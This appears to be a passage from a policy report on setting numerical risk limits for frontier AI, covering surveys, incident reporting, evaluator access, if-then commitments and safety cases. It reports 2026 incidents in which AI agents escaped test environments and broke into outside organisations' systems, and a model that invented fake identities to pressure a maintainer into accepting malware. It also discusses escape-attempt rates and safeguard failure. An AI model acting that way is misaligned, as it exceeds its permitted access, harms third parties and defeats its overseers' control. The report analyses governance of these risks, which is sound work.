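| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
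| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The participants came close to endorsing HSE's three bands. They wanted an unacceptable level and a broadly acceptable one (0.91), and thought companies should reduce risks between the two unless the cost was grossly disproportionate (0.90). But they were evenly balanced on whether crossing the upper level should stop a release, which is the purpose of a limit. About a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement.

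They also did not clearly favour any one way to justify a risk threshold. Expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) scored almost the same. On average, they did not support (−0.02) using the risks people seem to accept in everyday life, which HSE and the EPA had both consulted.

Participants from outside private companies tended to agree that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (0.70), as Koessler and colleagues propose, while those from private companies were roughly neutral (−0.08). Only about 25 participants identified themselves as working in the private sector, so the evidence for this difference is weak. Schuett and colleagues also warn that the survey did not include a question about whether thresholds were a good idea and may have implied that they were. The answers were also two years old by December 2026.

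Disagreement of this kind slows a rule only if the regulator waits for it to end. The EPA adopted its benzene figure about a year after proposing it, although hardly anyone had backed it. The survey's participants preferred panels that would include companies, governments, researchers and the people affected. Such panels might produce a more legitimate number, but they would probably take longer. The EU's AI standards needed agreement from an unusually diverse committee, and most of them were late.

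### Competition and political opposition

Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. They would all be better off if everyone took care, but a company that cuts corners can overtake those that don't. With a four-month doubling time, a developer that stops for four months to measure risk could fall one doubling behind a rival that carries on. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies race ahead at the expense of thorough safety work, and that their secrecy makes safety claims hard to check.

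Competition slows this work when it is voluntary. When a rule makes every company take the same measurements, none of them falls behind the others by waiting, so competition gives a careful company a reason to ask for the rule. Companies can still fall behind rivals in countries that have no such rule.

Political opposition is visible, but its effect on the pace of the work is hard to measure. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies in December but might wait until January. The proceedings could add to tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Bloomberg does not say that these tensions were the reason for the possible delay. There is even less evidence for numerical limits, because nobody has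 officially proposed one for opponents to block.

### The incidents of 2026

The strongest push for new AI rules in 2026 came from incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, got into other organisations' computers during training and testing. In July, more than 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June but reached no personal information. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

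Governments responded quickly:

- Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful systems, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.
- In October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling them.
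- Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* says it will consider six duties for AI companies, including prompt reporting and independent assessment, and will set up a new regulator.
- California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. Two days later the state published recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency powers, which Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes as an attempt to close a federal gap.

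None of these responses, as reported, sets an acceptable probability of harm. The federal practices come closest, calling for a structured risk assessment before each training run. But according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, a run should start or resume only if senior leadership "is satisfied with the risk levels", so the company's managers decide how much risk is acceptable. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September, makes seven recommendations, such as reporting near misses and requiring independent investigations of serious cases, but none sets a level of risk.

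An incident is good evidence that something can happen, but it gives little indication of how often. If one attack like the one on Hugging Face happens in a year, the 95 percent range for the underlying rate runs from once in 40 years to 5.6 times a year. A legislator can require companies to report such attacks without a more precise estimate, but could hardly defend a numerical limit on them. The incidents are even less informative about catastrophes, since none is known to have killed anyone.

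That may change with time. Three Mile Island took seven years to lead to numerical goals, so five months is too soon to conclude that AI incidents lead only to duties to report and audit. It is also unclear how much the incidents sped up those duties. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the federal practices to a White House plan of July 2025 and a NIST workshop in May 2026, both before the Hugging Face attack. The incidents could have sped up only the last three months of the fifteen-month project.

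Some critics blame the incidents on ordinary security lapses by the companies. If they are right, the obvious remedy is better isolation of test machines, which a regulator could require without estimating any risk.

Existing laws required companies to report few of these cases. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout has clearly met the definition of a critical incident that California, New York and Illinois share. In Europe, Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act does not apply during testing but does if the model escapes and affects the European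 market. On that reading, a company that contains every escape attempt has no duty to report how often its agents tried to escape, the figure an analyst would most want.

### Deadlines work on paper

Deadlines have worked for AI rules when the task was administrative, such as building a registration portal, which doesn't require knowing how dangerous a model is. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and by 10 November the state had opened a portal where large developers must register before the new year, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

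From January those developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The clock starts when the company concludes that one has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so, which means an unnoticed incident has no deadline. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police and told the department a few days later. Even if the tip had counted as critical, a 72-hour deadline would have saved almost no time. OpenAI told Australia about the health-statistics breach 84 days after it happened, but it had known for about a month, so a deadline could have saved most of that month.

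The committees writing standards for the EU's AI Act had substantive work to do as well as paperwork, and they missed their deadlines. An agency given two years to adopt a numerical limit for AI could probably do so on time, but the evidence for it might not be ready.

### Voluntary practice that becomes law

Regulators can save time by adopting what companies already do. Wildeford points out that early airlines agreed on safety practices through their trade associations, and that governments later based rules on those practices. He expects AI to follow a similar path, from one company's policy to joint commitments, then standard practice, and finally binding law. Trying a practice first also gives legislators some evidence that it works.

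Courts can give a voluntary practice legal force even sooner. Kierans and colleagues explain that American judges decide negligence by asking what was reasonable, and that following common custom is not always a defence. In 1932, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio. Most tugboats had none, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

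In a case about AI, the same reasoning would require an estimate of the probability of harm. For example, a safeguard that costs $2 million and halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss would reduce the expected loss from $10 million to $5 million. A company that left it out might therefore have acted unreasonably. Liability cases could force companies to produce such estimates before any regulator sets a limit, though a judge would decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, not whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

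Companies can also back out of voluntary practices. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but removed the commitment in 2025. Wildeford also doubts that AI leaves enough time. Airlines had decades, and they could learn from crashes that killed a limited number of people.

Basing a law on existing practice makes it faster to write, but the law then reflects whatever that practice contains. Aircraft designers were already using a limit of one in a billion when regulators wrote their later rules. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, and the laws that followed have so far required those rather than numerical risk limits.

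Regulators could instead borrow numbers and methods from older industries, saving the months or years they might spend choosing a figure. The experts in the survey mildly supported borrowing risk thresholds, but agreed somewhat more strongly (0.82) that borrowed thresholds may not suit AI. These views are compatible if a number is easier to borrow than a method of estimating the risk.

### Access for independent evaluators

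Outside evaluators can help gather evidence faster because they check a developer's tests while the model is still current. How much they find depends on the access the developer gives them. Ziosi and colleagues describe a range of access, from sending the model questions through its ordinary interface to examining its internal workings inside a secure facility. They cite research showing that testing only through the interface misses risks. Developers worry that deeper access could lead to leaks or theft, and evaluators may want to keep their tests secret so that nobody trains a model to pass them. Technical ways to protect both the model and the tests at once are still largely unexplored.

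Giving investigators access can help people learn from incidents. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. GovAI says that voluntary investigations of recent incidents have produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. European law does not require an independent investigation.

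Access is less useful if the developer controls the evaluator. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which the developer chose and paid the evaluator, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, having a regulator assign evaluators in rotation, and a legal right to publish. New York is trying another approach, a research centre at the state university in Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced systems independently.

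More outside testing also creates more chances for an agent to escape. Gemini's hacks happened during an outside laboratory's test. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, although its models had been told they were in an offline simulation. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to accept malware, and Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack. Evaluators can reduce such accidents by isolating their machines better, but a government that adds many test sites must also pay for that isolation.

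### Shared reports of incidents and near misses

The October federal practices introduced two definitions that could make reports from different companies comparable. A control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and exceeds its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. Both count even if they affect nobody outside the company, and agencies invite companies to share them.

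Such reports could supply part of what is missing from estimates of loss of control, where the hardest input is the chance that a system tries to get past its limits. If a developer logged 10 million agent tasks and found 50 attempts, of which five succeeded, then

chance of trying: 50 ÷ 10 million = 1 in 200,000

chance that safeguards fail: 5 ÷ 50 = 1 in 10

These figures would be far better than a guess if the developer's monitors caught nearly every attempt. But an agent sending a form to the wrong website is weak evidence of how often agents would attempt something catastrophic. The reports would also do little to improve estimates of misuse. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition treats an agent as instructed if an attacker directed it, for example through text hidden in a webpage.

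Honest reports carry a legal risk. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is as useful to a prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The California lawsuit may make other companies more careful about what they write down. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbour" arrangements that would protect companies that report early. These would bring in evidence sooner, but a government that promises too much protection gives up a way to punish carelessness.

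Evidence of incidents is also hard to preserve. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's workshop said a model may respond differently to similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its guidance on logs and look at how organisations share technical evidence. Until companies keep similar records, a combined database would mostly reflect differences in how they look for incidents.

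### AI that helps to measure AI

AI models could make studies faster, even though they also make them go out of date. For most of their cyberattack scenarios, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts instead of running a long study with human experts, but the simulated estimates could be far below the human ones.

AI can also help investigators. Straight Arrow reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the July attack because safety restrictions prevented OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models from helping. Those restrictions were meant to stop attackers, but in this case they slowed Hugging Face's investigation.

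People can check this kind of work. An investigator can compare a model's account of an attack with the server logs, and a specialist can strike an implausible scenario from a list of a thousand. There is no similar way to check a model's estimate of the chance of an event that has never happened. Running the model many times does not produce independent estimates, because the same mistake may affect every answer. If the model comes from the company whose products it is assessing, outsiders have a further reason to doubt the result. AI saves the most time in collecting and sorting evidence, and the least in judging the rare catastrophes for which a regulator would most want a limit.

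## What can be done before a number can be defended

Companies will keep releasing AI models while researchers work on better risk estimates, so someone has to decide each time whether the risk is acceptable. There are at least five views about how to make that decision, and any approach has to work even when the estimates are bad. In the ransomware example, the plausible number of ransoms a year ranged from about 2 to 260, even though police keep records of that crime. An estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

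### Rough commitments, revised often

Karnofsky wants AI companies to develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws, and improving it. The early versions are "if-then commitments", which he explained in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. A company sets a capability threshold and promises to delay any model that reaches it until the safeguards are ready. In his main example, the capability is talking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The company would then have to stop determined users from getting that advice and terrorists from stealing the model.

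Karnofsky expects other approaches to take decades because the evidence arrives late. To estimate the risk in his example, a company has to know which steps of weapons production AI can help with, which people it would help, and how well the safeguards work. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and there are no similar past attacks to count. Firm answers may be impossible until a dangerous model exists, and trying out rough safeguards might be the fastest way to collect the data. He therefore suggests that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

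He disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, the month after he published the argument, and worked on its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Fortune (2025). He later led the policy's rewrite. His approach suits AI companies because it lets them release models while the standards are unfinished, which is a reason to check it against what has happened since.

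Part of the record supports Karnofsky. Three leading companies had detailed frameworks when he wrote the primer, and by early 2026 twelve companies had frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, say these frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with getting many departments to work on the same problem, stopping people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. He believes the company would not have achieved as much without the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

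The revisions did much less to establish how large the risk was. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from such weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", and now thinks it was a mistake to expect that a model would visibly cross one clear line.

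Anthropic's commitments for more capable models implied that the company would have to protect those models from theft by governments. Its leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Williams and Freund point out that this gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached the threshold. The 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause.

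Critics objected in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to anything. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the first version to change a great deal, and that rigid promises can tie a company to measures that do little for safety. That is a fair defence of revising the policy. But Anthropic removed the requirement when it was about to become very expensive, and under his approach outsiders cannot tell whether a company changed its policy because it learned something or because it backed down.

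Frequent revision corrects mistakes that show up quickly. If a safeguard lets through 100 times as many dangerous answers as expected, the company can find out within days. But if the company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and it is really 1 in 100, there is a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. The company could easily take that as evidence that its estimate was right.

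### A strict limit now

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) would make developers prove that their systems are safe before release. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, sorts systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one of these would need a safety audit. For a system with two, the developer would need national authorities to approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is "below authorized levels", but the institute does not say what those levels should be. A system with all three would need a mathematical proof that people can control it and switch it off.

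Limits for ordinary hazards can at least set a maximum for the risk allowed from AI. If an AI system has a given yearly chance of killing everyone, each person's yearly chance of being killed by it is at least as high. A regulator who would not let a chemical plant impose a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death on one neighbour could hardly justify letting an AI company impose it on everybody. The table applies HSE's figures to a world of 8 billion people.

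| Yearly chance that everyone dies | HSE's view of the same risk to one person | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 times the upper figure for the public | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper figure for workers | 8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper figure for the public | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | 8,000 |

The ceiling is very generous, since no regulator would tolerate a factory that killed an average of 800,000 people a year. But ordinary limits do not provide a sensible target below it. The Dutch nuclear rule, which Koessler and colleagues quote, allows an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly chance of at most

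1 in 100,000 ÷ N²

The rule therefore permits an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. For 8 billion deaths, N is 800 million and the permitted chance is about 1 in 60 sextillion (6 × 10²²) a year. The rule was not written for human extinction, and no evidence could show that a system met such a limit.

Even the ceiling would be hard to meet. Suppose a system has 1,000 opportunities a year to escape its developer's control, always tries, and kills everyone if it succeeds. To stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguards may fail at most

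1 in 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 time in 10 million

By the zero-failure bound, showing this directly would take 30 million independent failed escape attempts by testers as capable as the system. If ten companies had to share the limit equally, each would need 300 million. A developer could run fewer attempts if it could show that the system rarely tries to escape, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

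The requirement for a mathematical proof is stricter still. The AI agents of 2026 carry out long tasks on their own, in many fields and often at an expert level, so they would probably have all three properties. Engineers cannot prove that such models are controllable. The Future of Life Institute hopes that AI systems will soon write software that engineers can verify, to replace today's models. Until then, its rule would effectively ban the most capable systems. The institute would probably accept this, because it thinks narrower tools can deliver almost all the benefits. But the case for a ban is different from the case for a numerical limit.

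The institute says it only wants AI treated like other industries. As an example, it says American reactors may operate only if experts approve a study putting the yearly risk of a meltdown below 1 in a million. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1 in 10,000, and the NRC does not decide licences by that benchmark. The mistake doesn't affect the ceiling argument, which is based on limits for the risk to one person.

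A strict limit also makes errors in the estimate matter more. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and a developer's estimate is 100 times too low, the government could approve a system whose actual chance is 1 in 100, and the public might then trust that system more than an unapproved one. An estimate that is 100 times too high could lead the government to block a system that would have been safe and useful.

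### Risk limits behind capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose letting a risk limit guide capability thresholds, which would make a company's decisions more consistent. A company that sets separate thresholds for hacking and for biology may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Measuring both risks in deaths or dollars per year would let it compare them. They also point out that companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model. Stating a figure would make that decision explicit.

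A hypothetical case shows how an error carries over. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model enables a major attack. It estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000 for a model that scores 40 on a test of dangerous abilities, and expects it to rise tenfold with every 10 points:

score 40: 1 in 100,000

score 50: 1 in 10,000

score 60: 1 in 1,000

The company therefore sets its threshold at 60. If all its estimates are 100 times too low, the threshold should have been 40, and a model just below 60 has nearly a 1 in 10 chance of enabling an attack. If the risk rose tenfold with every 5 points rather than every 10, the same error would shift the threshold by only 10 points. The size of the shift depends on how steeply risk rises with ability, which is also uncertain.

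Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggests a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests show a dangerous ability is near. A buffer of 20 points would cover the error in this example. But if scores kept rising as fast as Cybench scores did in 2025, models would pass through the buffer in about four months.

The main weakness of this approach is that the risk limit may not bind anyone. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a threshold that looks too lax if the model's abilities bring large benefits, or if the company has good reason to distrust its risk estimates. At present every company has good reason to distrust them, so any company could use the exception. As checks, they suggest telling the board or a regulator when the estimated risk passes the limit, and perhaps letting them veto the release. They also suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack,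 so that no single person can steer the overall estimate. The American nuclear goals, which they cite as a precedent, also worked indirectly, but the NRC held the goals and wrote the requirements, whereas an AI company would do both for itself.

### Waiting for the science

Some people think governments should delay regulation until researchers understand the risks better. Karnofsky rejects this view but accepts its premise that the science is immature. Rules based on poor science could obstruct useful work without making anyone safer, and they are hard to undo because every change to a law means another political fight. COSPAR's abandoned limit for Mars supports the case for waiting, since planners had to supply a growth figure that nobody could justify.

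Waiting does not by itself improve the science, because companies hold most of the data and have little reason to publish the damaging parts unless someone requires it. Waiting also leaves the present level of risk in place. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the total risk over 20 years is 0.2 percent. If the yearly chance is 100 times higher, the total is 18 percent, and a government that had not asked for estimates would have no figure to correct.

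The opposite policy, delaying AI development until risk management is mature, would avoid that danger but give up 20 years of benefits, perhaps to prevent a very small risk. Karnofsky thinks both kinds of delay look less appealing once people realise how long they might last.

He suggests some measures that a cautious legislator might accept now. A law could require companies to publish how they manage risk and have outsiders audit it, while letting the companies decide the details, which is close to what California has done. A government could also set up an institute that publishes findings but cannot enforce them, and give it more power later if it earns a good reputation. These measures don't require anyone to know the size of the risk, and they would help researchers find out.

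### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

Better estimates would not answer a more basic objection, which is that no single number can make a risk acceptable, because acceptability also depends on who bears the risk, who benefits, and whether the people exposed had a choice.

Suppose an AI system causes 100 deaths a year. If the risk is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's annual risk is 1 in 80 million, far below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But if all the deaths occur among 100,000 hospital patients whose hospitals never chose to use the system, each patient's annual risk is 1 in 1,000, HSE's upper figure for paid workers.

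Regulators can deal with part of this by setting more than one limit. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons, as Koessler and colleagues note. A limit on the risk to the most exposed group would cover the hospital case, if analysts knew which group that was. Identifying that group is easier for a gas terminal, whose neighbours can be found on a map, than for an AI system that people can use anywhere in the world.

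Consent is harder to include in a number. If every exposed person could veto a risk, no country could build a power station. People usually consent through a government they can vote out, which is a good reason for regulators rather than companies to set the limits. But most of the people exposed to an American AI system cannot vote in American elections. An international agreement would reduce this problem but not remove it, because many governments do not represent their people well.

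The objection therefore shows that a number is not enough, especially one a company chose for itself, but a number could still be useful. A government that set no limit would still be allowing some people to bear risks they had not accepted. Agreement also depends on the estimate. If people accept a risk of 1 in a million and the estimate turns out to be 100 times too low, someone has to ask them again, because they have not accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000.

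Governments could begin consulting the public on these questions now, because people can discuss who should bear a risk before anyone can measure it. If the discussion starts only when the estimates are ready, it will add years to the process.

### Provisional rules

People who disagree about the right approach could still accept some of the same temporary measures. One is a trial period like the NRC's, in which regulators apply proposed limits to real cases but do not base decisions on them. For AI, regulators could ask companies to estimate the risk of models already on the market and compare the estimates with several possible limits. If a model's estimated risk were below every limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, or above every one, regulators could judge that model without first choosing a limit.

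An estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 does little direct harm in a trial, but the trial might not reveal the mistake, because the same faulty method could produce all the estimates. The trial also has to be short, because models change quickly.

A wide safety margin gives more direct protection. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a regulator could require estimates below 1 in a million, so that an estimate 100 times too low would still leave the true risk within the limit. Whether a margin of 100 is enough depends on how the errors combine. Suppose an estimate multiplies six inputs, each of which has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true risk has about a 1 in 400 chance of being more than 100 times the central estimate. If the errors are perfectly correlated, because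 the analyst has misjudged what AI can do, the chance is about 1 in 8.

With the margin, a regulator will block some systems that actually meet the limit. Koessler and colleagues would accept more of these mistakes when the possible harm is large and irreversible. That seems right for a system that might kill millions of people, but a margin of 100 would be excessive for one whose worst possible failure is a billing error.

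Safety cases can work without a numerical limit. The developer explains why a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the reviewer treats the system as unsafe unless the argument is convincing. According to Buhl and colleagues, industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics said that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of a whole system. British regulators must approve a safety case before an operator can run a railway or an offshore oil installation.

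Anthropic followed the same logic when it added safeguards in May 2025. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer can therefore lead to a decision even when the evidence is inconclusive.

A good safety case also shows where a hundredfold error could come from. If a developer relies on one safeguard that stops 99 percent of attacks, and attackers find a way round it, 100 times as many attacks will succeed. A reviewer can see this from the argument and ask for a second safeguard that does not fail for the same reasons. But reviewers can miss such weaknesses, and critics say that safety cases give false assurance. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence about how well they work. They suggest that, as an interim step, governments could require developers to submit safety cases without yet having the power to block a release,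 so that officials can practise reviewing them.

Governments could also put an expiry date on each approval. A developer might have to make its case again every six months, or sooner if the model gains new abilities, and withdraw the model if the case fails. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100 instead of the estimated 1 in 10,000, the public would face a risk of about 0.5 percent before the next review. The review helps only if someone has gathered new evidence and the developer has not published the model's weights.

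An expiry date on the regulation itself has the opposite effect, because the safeguards disappear if legislators do nothing. A scheduled revision is safer, since the old rule stays in force until a new one replaces it. Anthropic's current policy requires something similar, a report on overall risk every three to six months. But Williams and Freund point out that the company mostly judges its own progress, and that the policy requires outside review of a report only in narrow circumstances.

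To reduce the problem Anthropic's critics identified, a regulator could let companies tighten their thresholds at any time but loosen them only on scheduled dates and with outside approval. A company could then respond the same day to new evidence that a risk was 100 times higher than estimated. If the risk turned out to be 100 times lower, the company would lose a few months of sales while it waited for the next date.
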